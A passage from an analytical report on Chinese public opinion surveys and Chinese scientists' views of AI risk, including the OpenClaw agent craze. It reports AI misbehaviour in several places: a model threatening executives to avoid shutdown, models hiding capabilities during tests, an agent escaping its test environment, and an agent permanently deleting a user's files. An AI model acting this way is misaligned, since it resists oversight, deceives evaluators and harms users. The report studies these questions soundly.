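| Italy | 4.85 | 5.12 | 5.10 | 4.45 |

Chinese respondents agreed, on average, that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. Their agreement was 0.7 of a point lower than Americans' and about the same as Italians'. They agreed with this statement more than with any of the other three risk statements, including the one about jobs. This suggests that the Chinese public's worries about AI extend beyond everyday applications.

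However, the statement is about "unchecked" AI development, which in Chinese is *bu shou kongzhi* (不受控制), "not subject to control". A respondent can accept that uncontrolled AI would be dangerous while feeling sure that the government will control it. Agreement therefore shows that people find the danger conceivable, but it is much weaker evidence that they expect it.

China's average for losing control over our lives was the lowest of the nine, at 4.20, barely above neutral and more than a point below the American figure. AI scientists use "loss of control" in a somewhat different sense. An algorithm that decides who gets a loan or a hospital bed could take control over someone's life while doing exactly what its operators want. The low Chinese score may reflect comfort with automated decisions as much as confidence that engineers can keep advanced AI under control.

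The order reverses on benefits, where China had the highest average of the nine. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats (5.14) than that unchecked AI could pose one (4.89), while Americans agreed much more strongly with the second statement (5.59) than the first (4.44). Respondents in Taiwan were almost as hopeful about benefits as those in mainland China but saw the risks much as Europeans do, so high hopes evidently don't have to come with low worry.

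Jungherr and colleagues also asked directly about human control of weapons. Chinese respondents' average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 5.49. This was again the lowest of the nine (the American average was 6.05), but it was higher than Chinese agreement with any statement about the risks of AI. Of six military uses of AI, Chinese respondents, like those everywhere else, considered a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention the least appropriate. They still rated it 4.98, on the approving side of the scale, compared with 4.31 in the United States.

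Small differences in these averages mean little. China's gap with Italy on existential threats is well within sampling error. The German questionnaire uses the statement that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat, while the English version uses "could". The stronger wording probably lowered German agreement. The gaps between China and the United States are much too large to be sampling error, although translation and differences in how people answer surveys may account for part of them.

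### Worry between 2019 and 2023

The best source on whether Chinese opinion is changing is a pair of surveys by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, which Yang and Zhang (2024) compare in *Cognition and Empowerment*. The academy surveyed 4,000 adult internet users in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. They came from 20 cities, so the results don't cover the countryside. Yang and Zhang report most attitudes as scores out of 100 for how strongly people agree with a statement, not as percentages of people.

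Agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points in those four years. Agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell among both young and old, and among people with and without a degree. Attention to AI also fell, from 67.5 points to 59.8. More people said they were anxious about keeping up with technology, especially those over 35 and those without a degree. Fear that AI may take one's own job scored about 45 points, and somewhat higher among the young and the less educated.

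Respondents worried mostly about risks that could affect them personally. Before the 2023 survey, 49.4 per cent had followed news of fraudsters using AI for telephone and online scams, more than had followed any other AI story in the news. Two months before the survey, police had publicised the case of a businessman in Fuzhou who lost 4.3 million yuan (roughly 600,000 dollars) to such a scam in ten minutes. In Fu's terms, this kind of fraud is an application risk.

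By July 2023, more than 80 per cent of respondents had encountered facial recognition and 65 per cent smart-home devices, but only 12.5 per cent had encountered "robot writing", the nearest item on the list to a chatbot. Their growing worry about "artificial intelligence" therefore mostly concerned cameras, speakers and scams, and is weak evidence of an early reaction to frontier AI.

Yang and Zhang describe the public mood as having become calmer and more rational. The data show that people became less optimistic and more worried, but not whether this was rational. The same is true of views of the technology race, where agreement that China's AI is in the world's top tier fell from about 70 points to 60 and more people agreed that it could not match America's. Yang and Zhang attribute this change to ChatGPT and OpenAI's video generator Sora, although OpenAI unveiled Sora only in 2024, after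 the second survey.

The trend from 2019 to 2023 seems to conflict with the later polls. Ipsos found that more Chinese people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI in 2025 than in 2022, and Edelman measured a nine-point rise in trust between November 2023 and October 2025, compared with two points in the United States. Opinion may have soured and then recovered as useful chatbots spread. Worry and approval may also have risen together, since people can become more aware of scams while growing more attached to the tools. Across all the countries Ipsos surveyed, both nervousness and belief in AI's benefits rose between 2024 and 2025. No pollster has asked comparable Chinese samples the same questions throughout the period, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

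### The students of Tsinghua and Peking University

Corvino and Li asked the fullest set of questions about AI's dangers, but their respondents were very unlike the general public. Between 18 and 20 April 2024, they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. Many graduates of these universities go on to run companies, ministries and laboratories. Corvino and Li recruited through online forums open only to students of each university and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan. About 60 per cent of respondents were men, which is probably close to the proportion at the two universities.

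They took much of the wording from American polls, especially one by the research group Rethink Priorities. The table compares the students' answers with those of American adults in polls from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is rough, because the American polls were older, covered all adults and sometimes used different answer options.

| Question | Students, April 2024 | American adults, 2022–2023 |
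|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree, 7% disagree | 35% see more benefits than drawbacks |
| Worry about AI's effects on daily life | 49% worry little or not at all | 72% worry little or not at all |
| Pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% support, 43% oppose | 51–61% support, 19–25% oppose |
| Government should regulate AI | 85% agree, 6% disagree | 55–82% support some form of regulation |
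| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% agree, 33% disagree | 67% think it at least moderately likely |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% think extinction from AI at least somewhat likely |

The published article's summary contains two misprints. It gives support for regulation as 31 per cent, but the results for that question show 85.3 per cent in favour. It also gives the figure for cooperation with the United States as 7 per cent instead of 60.7.

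The students were far more hopeful than Americans about what AI will do for society, but they were also more likely to worry about its effects on their own lives. Among women, 76 per cent expected more good than harm, compared with 83 per cent of men.

Chinese respondents seem to want rules that let AI development continue, which is roughly what their government offers. A large majority wanted the government to regulate AI, but only about a third wanted to stop large-scale development for six months. An earlier Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing organisation run by Zeng Yi, shows the same preference. It found that 27.4 per cent supported pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and 5.65 per cent supported pausing all research on large models, while 90.81 per cent wanted every large model used in social services to follow a mandatory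 framework for ethics, safety and governance.

The students ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the ranking is weak evidence of a distinctively Chinese view. The share who thought AI could threaten the human race, 17 per cent, is more distinctive.

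When asked to rank the risks of AI by how much they concerned them, 26.64 per cent of the students put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk. Existential risk received the second-highest number of first places. When Corvino and Li took the full rankings into account, it came third, behind surveillance and misinformation and ahead of political tension, inequality and bias. The welfare of AI systems came last.

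Existential risk ranked high among AI's dangers even though most students thought it unlikely. The two questions measure different things. A student who gives AI a small chance of ending humanity might well rank pandemics above it as a cause of extinction, but still find that small chance more troubling than biased hiring software. Both results could also come from a minority who take the danger very seriously. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either is compatible with the view that AI is mostly good.

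The top place for surveillance is also notable because the state itself often uses the technology, and because Fu's two levels leave this risk out. Students named it even though they had to submit their WeChat identities to be paid.

Most students (60.7 per cent) disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 25.7 per cent agreed. Corvino and Li take this as a sign that students consider cooperation necessary for safety. Students who expected AI to be unsafe with or without cooperation would also have disagreed, but there were probably few of them, given how many expected AI to do more good than harm, so the interpretation is reasonable. The view that cooperation is necessary also matches what Fu told Kissinger in 2019, and it is the official position, which made it an easy answer to give.

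No American poll in the comparison asked the same thing. The closest, a 2023 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, found that 59 per cent of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare. But in a separate poll by the institute that year, 71 per cent of American adults disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China.

### Points of agreement and missing questions

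The international polls and the student survey find that most Chinese respondents expect AI to do more good than harm, by a much larger margin than Americans do. When pollsters ask about specific harms, people readily mention fraud, surveillance and job losses, so Fu was right that application risks are a large part of how the public sees AI safety. The evidence for her second level is weaker. Chinese respondents can imagine AI as a threat to humanity, and some rank it high among their concerns, but there is little sign that most expect it to happen.

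The Chinese public strongly supports AI regulation wherever researchers have measured it, and is also optimistic about AI. This is some evidence against the idea that an optimistic public would resist safety rules. The findings are less encouraging for people who want China to slow AI development, since even the mildest form of the pause was unpopular.

The most obvious gap in the surveys concerns views of the government. Edelman asked people in Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States whether they trust government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI, but it left both this question and political leaning out of its survey in China. Stanford HAI's chart of how far people trust their own governments to regulate AI responsibly also omits China; the United States came last, at 31 per cent. The students' 85 per cent shows that they want the state to regulate AI, but not whether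 they think it would do so well or whom they would want to regulate the state's own use of AI.

The surveys also include few questions about frontier development. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether unchecked AI could be an existential threat, but not how likely people think that is or how soon it might happen. None of the questions described here cover whether an AI system might resist being shut down, or how much economic growth people would give up to prevent that. The findings on cooperation with the United States come from students at two universities in Beijing, so they can't be generalized to the whole country.

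The answers about human survival are also becoming outdated quickly. The students answered in April 2024, and Ipsos finished its fieldwork for Jungherr and colleagues in early March 2026. Both surveys came before July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and President Xi warned a national audience about loss of control.

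## Why Chinese survey answers are so favourable

Observers have offered several reasons for the Chinese public's hopeful answers about AI. People may have gained so much from technology that they expect more of the same, or they may fear being left behind. Perhaps they hear mostly good news about AI, or expect the state to keep it under control. The polls may also overstate how hopeful people are. These explanations can all be true at once, so the question is how much each one accounts for.

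### Gains within one lifetime

People whose lives have improved with every new technology have good reason to welcome the next one. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times article from March 2026, quotes the technology writer Afra Wang on her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock that got her children to school on time. She now shops online by phone, and delivery drones fly above her flat. Zilan Qian writes in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025.

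Chinese consumers also have access to useful AI products. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots save people from queuing at hospitals, and most of the leading models are free. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) likewise cites everyday benefits and a society used to rapid change, though a state news agency would naturally favour that explanation.

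Indonesia provides some support for the idea that rapid development makes people favourable to AI. It has also developed quickly, and its people are about as excited about AI as China's, which is hard to explain by anything peculiar to Chinese politics. But Chinese city dwellers grew more worried about AI between 2019 and 2023, even though their phones and trains kept improving, which counts against the idea. A better test would compare the regions that gained most from China's transformation with the north-east, where many people lost their livelihoods.

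### The last bus

Qian's argument starts with those losses. In 1997 the government decided to keep strategic state enterprises and let the others restructure, merge or collapse, under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and the north-east was hit hardest. They lost much more than wages, because the work unit (*danwei*) also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare. Meanwhile the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in ten years.

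As some people grew rich and others lost everything, many concluded that those who failed had not tried hard enough. The anthropologist Xiang Biao described the result as a "last bus" mentality, a fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. Qian sees it in the later rushes to learn English and then coding, and in the AI crash courses that more than 250,000 people paid for in 2023.

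People who consider AI unavoidable may tell a pollster that it is beneficial for that reason. Qian contrasts them with Americans who call for a pause and so must believe someone can still steer the technology. Chinese workers laid off in the 1990s had no such control. The belief that AI is unavoidable may partly explain why only about a third of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities supported a six-month pause.

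The best evidence comes from an August 2026 survey by Tencent and Fudan University, reported by 刘 (2026) in *AI会不会抢走工作？* for China News Service. In it, 62.0 per cent of respondents feared losing out to people who were better at using AI, while 54.3 per cent feared AI would take their jobs. Skilled users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an index of personal anxiety, but also 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could adapt. A question about trust or excitement would probably measure the confidence and miss the anxiety. Tencent sells AI tools, so it benefits if workers feel they must learn to use them, but it had no obvious reason to invent the finding that skilled users, its best customers, are more anxious.

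Edelman found that even poor Chinese respondents were less afraid of being left behind than rich Americans, which is the main problem for Qian's argument. Qian could reply that people who have already taken up AI don't expect to be left behind, but then both fear and its absence would support the argument, and no poll could count against it. A more informative test would be whether people who fear for their jobs take up AI sooner than equally skilled people who don't.

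The link to the 1990s is also weaker than the essay suggests. Chinese people under 35 were children at the time or not yet born, and they trust AI as much as those over 54 do. Qian answers that the mentality spread across regions and classes. That may be right, but youth unemployment, which Qian puts at close to 17 per cent, could make young people just as anxious without any memory of the layoffs.

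### Official messages and removed posts

The Chinese government promotes AI energetically. Under its AI+ plan of August 2025, it aims for AI to reach more than 70 per cent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. According to the article in The Star, crashes involving self-driving vehicles drew wide attention online before censors removed posts about them, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. China also bans independent trade unions, which in the West have been among AI's loudest critics.

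Companies also contribute to the lack of bad news about AI. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) describes firms that avoid mass layoffs to preserve stability and instead cut jobs quietly as AI tools replace roles. People who hear little about crashes and job losses will naturally see fewer drawbacks in AI.

It is unclear how much censorship and official messages affect opinion. The New York Times wrote only that officials "may" be silencing pessimists, and gave no count of the posts they removed. Taiwan is a rough comparison because it has a free press and shares much of the mainland's culture. People there are almost as hopeful about AI but more worried. If politics explains that difference, censorship and official messages do more to reduce worry than to create hope. But the two societies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is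 only suggestive.

Official messages are also less cheerful than this explanation implies. *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the official trade union newspaper warned that AI could displace 70 million jobs and called for oversight of algorithms. On 23 October the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines telling local governments to "exercise prudence" about how fast and widely they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. *China’s AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) describes such a clear call to slow adoption as new, but finds that the government still strongly favours spreading the technology. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that the guidelines also give priority to AI in dangerous work and in sectors with labour shortages.

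Cheerful propaganda does not always succeed either. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a 1999 pop song that mentions Windows 98, as "New Bot", a song about AI and robots. Qian reports that it never became a hit. People kept listening to the original and left comments lamenting that such an optimistic time would never return.

### Confidence that the state will step in

Respondents can also think AI is dangerous and still rate it highly if they expect the government to deal with the danger. Some Chinese parents told the New York Times that they let their children use AI toys and educational tools because they believed the government would not permit harmful ones. Lily Kuo suggests in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up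 those responsible.

This would explain why Chinese respondents worry relatively little about losing control over their lives, and why they can agree that "unchecked" AI threatens humanity without sounding alarmed. It fits less well with the students' strong support for regulation, since people satisfied with the current rules have less reason to ask for more.

Some users have already seen the rules fail. A Chinese feminist group found tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes openly available on social media, and its attempts to report the images failed. If many people have had such experiences and still approve of AI, confidence in the state can't be the main reason for their approval. Pollsters could settle much of this question by asking whether people trust the government to control AI.

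### The limits of polling

Qian argues that most of the polls' questions are too blunt to separate enthusiasm from resignation. Someone who says they trust AI might mean they trust the technology in general, its answers, or its power to bring opportunities they can't risk missing. In one survey Qian cites, 95 per cent of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49 per cent believed it would replace jobs.

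The choice of question matters. In the KPMG survey, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweigh its risks. A few months later, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents to the Ipsos survey said AI had more benefits than drawbacks. But Americans were also more positive in the Ipsos survey, so the gap between the two countries was at least 34 points in both. Blunt questions can't fully explain the favourable Chinese answers either, because Jungherr and colleagues used seven-point scales and China still scored highest on benefits.

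The effect of the pollsters' reliance on online panels is harder to assess. The urban, educated people in these panels are more likely to have used a good chatbot or ridden in a driverless taxi. Adjusting for age and education didn't close the gaps between countries in the Melbourne survey, but such adjustments can't account for the views of people who never go online.

Respondents may also be careful about what they say. One of the two people who surveyed the Tsinghua and Peking students, an American working with a Chinese colleague, later told readers that the pair had not sought approval from any Chinese authority and that nobody gave them trouble. The students they spoke to seemed relaxed and mostly amused, because private surveys are so unusual in China, though the surveyor stressed that this was only an impression.

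The student survey is still useful evidence, particularly because the students ranked surveillance as their top concern about AI, which people trying to please the authorities would be unlikely to do. But students may speak more freely about human extinction than about the government. Caution is therefore more likely to have inflated the 85 per cent support for state regulation than to have hidden widespread fear of AI.

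### The OpenClaw rush of spring 2026

OpenClaw is an AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, connects to a language model, and can answer email, manage files or book hotels. Chinese users called installing it "raising a lobster" because its logo is a lobster.

The first official warning about OpenClaw came before the craze. AI Safety in China reports that on 5 February 2026 the industry ministry used its database of software vulnerabilities to warn of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In early March, Tencent and Baidu still drew crowds to events where staff helped people install the software. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi announced subsidies of 2 million to 10 million yuan to attract developers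 of open-source projects. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) observed that local governments were competing for OpenClaw business while Beijing urged caution.

Warnings about OpenClaw then spread alongside enthusiasm for it. On 8 March, Xinhua introduced OpenClaw to its WeChat readers and warned of its risks (Global Times, *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw*, 2026). Two days later, the national cyber emergency team called its default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). By then, less than a week after OpenClaw went viral, disappointed users could pay 299 yuan to have someone come to their home and remove it (City News Service, *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades*, 2026).

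On 17 March the Ministry of State Security published a "safe lobster farming manual" for users of the AI agent OpenClaw. It warns about malicious plugins, excessive permissions, data theft and attackers taking over a device, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026). The manual's title soon passed a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times. A photograph in Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) shows people queuing with their laptops outside Baidu's Beijing offices on the day the manual came out.

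Censorship explains little of this rush, since the authorities were publicising the risks themselves. People using OpenClaw were not necessarily defying the authorities either, because the manual told them how to use it safely. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) describes further advice for individuals and companies on 22 March. Regulators were stricter with the state's own computers, and banned employees of government agencies and state-owned enterprises from deploying the agent, according to The Wire China (2026).

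Users had mixed motives. Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker, told Reuters that OpenClaw could help with practical tasks, and hoped it would organise his specialist knowledge better than a chatbot. The blogger Yuan Guoxing said that people who install a lobster fear they can't afford to keep it, while those who don't fear falling behind. Some promoters exploited the fear of falling behind. GMT8 Press' *Scams, malicious traffic redirection, TikTok warns of "lobster" related security issues* (2026) reports that on 11 March the video platform Douyin complained of posts telling people to learn to raise lobsters or be "eliminated by the times".

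Many users also switched to Chinese versions, which they considered safer or easier to control, so confidence in domestic oversight probably played a part. That confidence was not always justified. When a consultant in Shanghai asked Tencent's version to sort his files into two folders, it permanently erased dozens of documents, including client reports. He told The Wire China that he would never let AI touch his work computer again.

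The OpenClaw queues illustrate Qian's point that enthusiasm and fear can look the same from outside. A pollster who asked people queueing outside Baidu whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks might well have heard yes from both the curious pensioner and the worried office worker. We can't tell from the queues how common each motive was.

### Worry about work

Questions about trust also miss many people's fears for their jobs. ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. Fei said that even if AI turns out to be a disaster, "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it". He would presumably count as a user in any survey of AI use, and perhaps as someone who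 accepts AI.

Shujing He, an analyst in Beijing, told the agency that there seems to be far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere, and that people who worry about being replaced are often eager to try AI businesses of their own. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator, has been getting more work by helping to train a translation model, but says pay in the industry is less than half what it was years ago. Chen (2026), in *For China’s tech workers, AI ‘optimisation’ sounds like ‘unemployment’*, reports that the corporate term "optimisation" has come to sound like unemployment to Chinese office workers.

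*Survey reveals job concerns in time of AI* (Zhou, 2026) reports that around 80 per cent of mid- to high-net-worth parents worry about how AI will affect their children's future employment, though only about a quarter have taken concrete action. Such parents are probably well represented in the online panels that produce the most favourable figures about AI.

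## What Chinese researchers say about frontier risk

Polls show that many people in China can imagine AI threatening humanity, but don't show how they think it would happen. A small number of senior Chinese scientists have explained their reasoning in speeches, papers and interviews. Most of them lead laboratories or advise the government. They generally care more about making AI development safer than about reducing it. Their Chinese critics mostly doubt that today's models are as powerful as people say.

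### Models that deceive

Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, gave one of the best-known Chinese warnings about frontier AI in June 2025. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said, as quoted by MIRI from a Hong Kong newspaper. He called for attention to "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Daniel Fu, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports his example of a model that tried to avoid a shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives. Fu found the example on a Chinese science news site, so Yao's warning also reached readers in China.

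One model's threats don't prove that every intelligent model will deceive. Yao presumably reasons that a system with a goal has a motive to hide anything that would make people switch it off, and that a more intelligent system is better at recognising that motive and at lying. Evidence for his view has since grown. By September 2026, TC260 was citing reports of models that recognised tests and concealed their capabilities.

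A month after that warning, Yao added a point from his own field, theoretical computer science. In an interview at the World AI Conference, he said that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, comes without theoretical guarantees (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A mathematician can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order, but nobody can prove anything similar about how a large model will respond to a request it has never seen, so developers have to rely on tests. Yao's two points are more troubling together, because tests are least reliable when the system can deceive the testers.

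Yao wants stronger safety governance. In October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed it too, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, thinks people can lose control of machines that aren't very intelligent. In 2022 he told an internet conference in Wuzhen that researchers had expected this only once robots approached human intelligence, but it had already happened with rudimentary machines. He was referring to how hard neural networks are to control, and he often complains that they are unreliable and impossible to explain. He also sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. Logogram's 2026 newsletter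 essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* translates the Wuzhen remark and many similar ones.

Zhang recommends thorough evaluation, supervision from research through to use, and plans for when something goes wrong. He wants legal constraints to deal with deliberate misuse. He was less prescient in 2022, when he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to make weapons. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problems he raises.

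### Superintelligence with no reason to protect people

In July 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind, and that giving it one might take decades. In a March 2024 interview with Concordia AI, he said that a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants. On this view, AI could be dangerous without hating people if it were indifferent to them and they were in its way.

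Zeng takes the comparison with animals further in a quotation in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). He asks why a superintelligence should be kind to humans if humans can't treat other living things with kindness, and concludes that humanity is the main obstacle to coexistence. The comparison seems the weakest part of his argument, because how people treat ants has no obvious bearing on a machine's goals, unless the machine learns its values from human behaviour.

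Zeng's original point was that anyone who wants to build a superintelligence should be able to explain why it would look after people, and this doesn't depend on the ant analogy. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was still no practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

In 2020, Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity expert at Guangzhou University, warned that AI systems might evolve until they needed to defend their "right to survive" and would then harm people to do so. Unlike Zeng's scenario, Fang's requires an AI that values its own existence.

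Zeng has gone further than most of his colleagues in asking developers to slow down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zeng signed it and told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao why (Shen, 2023). He said AI companies were all rushing into large models, but few talked about how to prevent the risks. Six months would not be long enough to solve the problem, he said, but it would be much better than no preparation. He thought the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change.

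He still held this position in February 2026, when he told a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, why safety should come first in any work on superintelligence. China Daily published excerpts in English in *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the heading "Better slow than sorry".

### Pauses, shields and budgets

As early as 2015, Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, wrote about machines that could surpass the human brain. Such a "superbrain" could work without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but said it remained to be seen whether we would meet angels or devils.

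In 2021 Huang and six other researchers published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. They named three sources of risk: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable "consciousness", by which they seem to mean an AI's awareness of its situation and its ability to evade control. Logogram found their solutions confused. The researchers call evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program through variation and selection, a feasible way to give AGI human values, but in the next paragraph they say that this would be extremely difficult and that only a copy of the whole human brain would work.

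Huang also signed the 2023 pause letter. In a mid-2025 interview, however, he said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear, meaning that they should speed up work on defences rather than limit AI's capabilities. The two positions are compatible if a pause gives people time to build defences, but his emphasis had changed. He still forecasts AGI around 2045, which would leave plenty of time for that work. If Yao is right that AGI is coming faster than expected, Huang's plan looks much riskier.

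Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to keep pace with capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because equal progress on both would plot as a 45-degree line on a graph. The principle is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit.

In a related paper, Zhou and his co-authors arrange safety techniques in three layers. The first is basic training that makes a model's behaviour approximately acceptable. The second lets people intervene more precisely, and the third has the system reflect on its own actions and improve its understanding of human values. They expect advanced AI to depend increasingly on the second and third layers. Yao's warning is a serious problem for the third, because a deceptive model could claim to be reflecting sincerely while pursuing something else. Logogram also finds that the paper identifies useful research areas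 but doesn't give a detailed plan.

Zhou has an opportunity to influence the rules. According to AI Safety in China, he chaired the first meeting of a TC260 working group on 31 March 2026, where he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results.

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), compared AI with nuclear technology in 2023. He said that if humankind had a choice, it might have been best never to discover dangerous materials such as uranium. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a Concordia report, lists him, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, as supporters of minimum levels of spending or staffing on safety. They suggested figures between 10 and 20 per cent. A speaker in a Chinese discussion translated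 by the newsletter ChinaTalk defended a similar share by comparing AI with nuclear power, where supposedly 95 per cent of research money goes to safety.

Xue Lan, the governance scholar at Tsinghua, discussed AI risks with the People's Daily in July 2026, the month of Xi's speech in Shanghai. He divided them into misuse, loss of control and effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning, according to a translation by Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy debates. He feared that AI could improve itself in a continuous cycle without human engineers, so that nobody would know how capable it might become. He said humanity must avoid that stage and keep ultimate control.

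Xue said more people in the industry were asking whether it was time for a pause, but he did not call for one. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improvement and did not answer the question. He also praised China for introducing rules quickly when a problem emerges. This works well for fraud, but quick rules would come too late for a system that had already escaped control, and Xue himself said that AI requires preparation in advance.

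### Doubts about large models and about slowing down

Few prominent Chinese scientists or company founders argue publicly that superhuman AI would be harmless. Sceptics more often doubt that large language models deserve the attention they get.

Daniel Fu collected several examples of scepticism about AI's capabilities. Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation, said that people exaggerate isolated successes and promise too much. Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the CAC, said in April 2025 that large models were still far from being real production tools. Models have since proved more useful than these doubts suggested, and some of the behaviour that frightens safety researchers has appeared in tests. This weakens the case for dismissing the risk of models taking control on the grounds that they are not capable enough to be useful.

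Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for AGI in Beijing, called the AI field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". He doubts the route to AGI that most companies have chosen, and thinks the enthusiasm for large models has pushed more basic research aside. His institute does that kind of research, so he has an interest in the argument. Despite these doubts, he warned members of China's top political advisory body that AGI could escape control and called for giving it human values.

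Others think AGI is possible but distant. According to a text on the website of Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, it could take ten or even twenty years. Yao and Zhang (2024), of Fudan University, accept in the abstract of *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that AI might lead to human extinction, but say that obstacles remain to the general AI this would require. A distant date is a reason to worry less today, but it doesn't justify delaying research that might take decades.

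Company leaders have made more practical objections. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, said in 2023 that building one foundation model after another was a tremendous waste of resources, and that developers should build applications on a few of them instead. Baidu already had its own model, so this advice served its interests. In November 2025 Chen Deli of DeepSeek accepted that AI could cause serious harm and said technology companies would have to become "protectors" of society. But he thought a slowdown was unlikely because "everyone is trying to profit from it". DIGITIMES reports that DeepSeek remains committed to building AGI.

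Huawei's Eric Xu came closest to saying that falling behind was the more urgent problem when he spoke of speeding up to feel the risks. In April 2023, Zeng's centres surveyed 566 people in China about the pause letter. In CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), opponents of a pause gave related reasons, saying that large models did more good than harm, that governance could accompany development, and that nobody would really stop. A few thought the fears meaningless because AI could never have abilities beyond human imagination.

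Dong Ting makes a more original criticism in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), an article republished by Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua. She asks why a supposed threat to human survival has not brought countries together, and answers that countries and companies define AI risk to suit themselves. She argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley's companies essential partners in controlling the danger. In her account, Europe stresses ethics and trustworthiness, which suits its experience as a regulator, and China calls safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

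Dong is probably right that interests influence which risks get attention. But that doesn't show which risks are real, and she says herself that robust safeguards remain essential. For example, whether a model hides its abilities during a test is a factual question, regardless of who benefits from asking it. Her argument is stronger against the demand for a single global agreement on AI risk, which she considers neither achievable nor necessary.

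### Signatures, speeches and interviews as evidence

Zeng and Huang signed the pause letter, and Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Other experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported the pause, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, while some practitioners complained that the letter spread fear.

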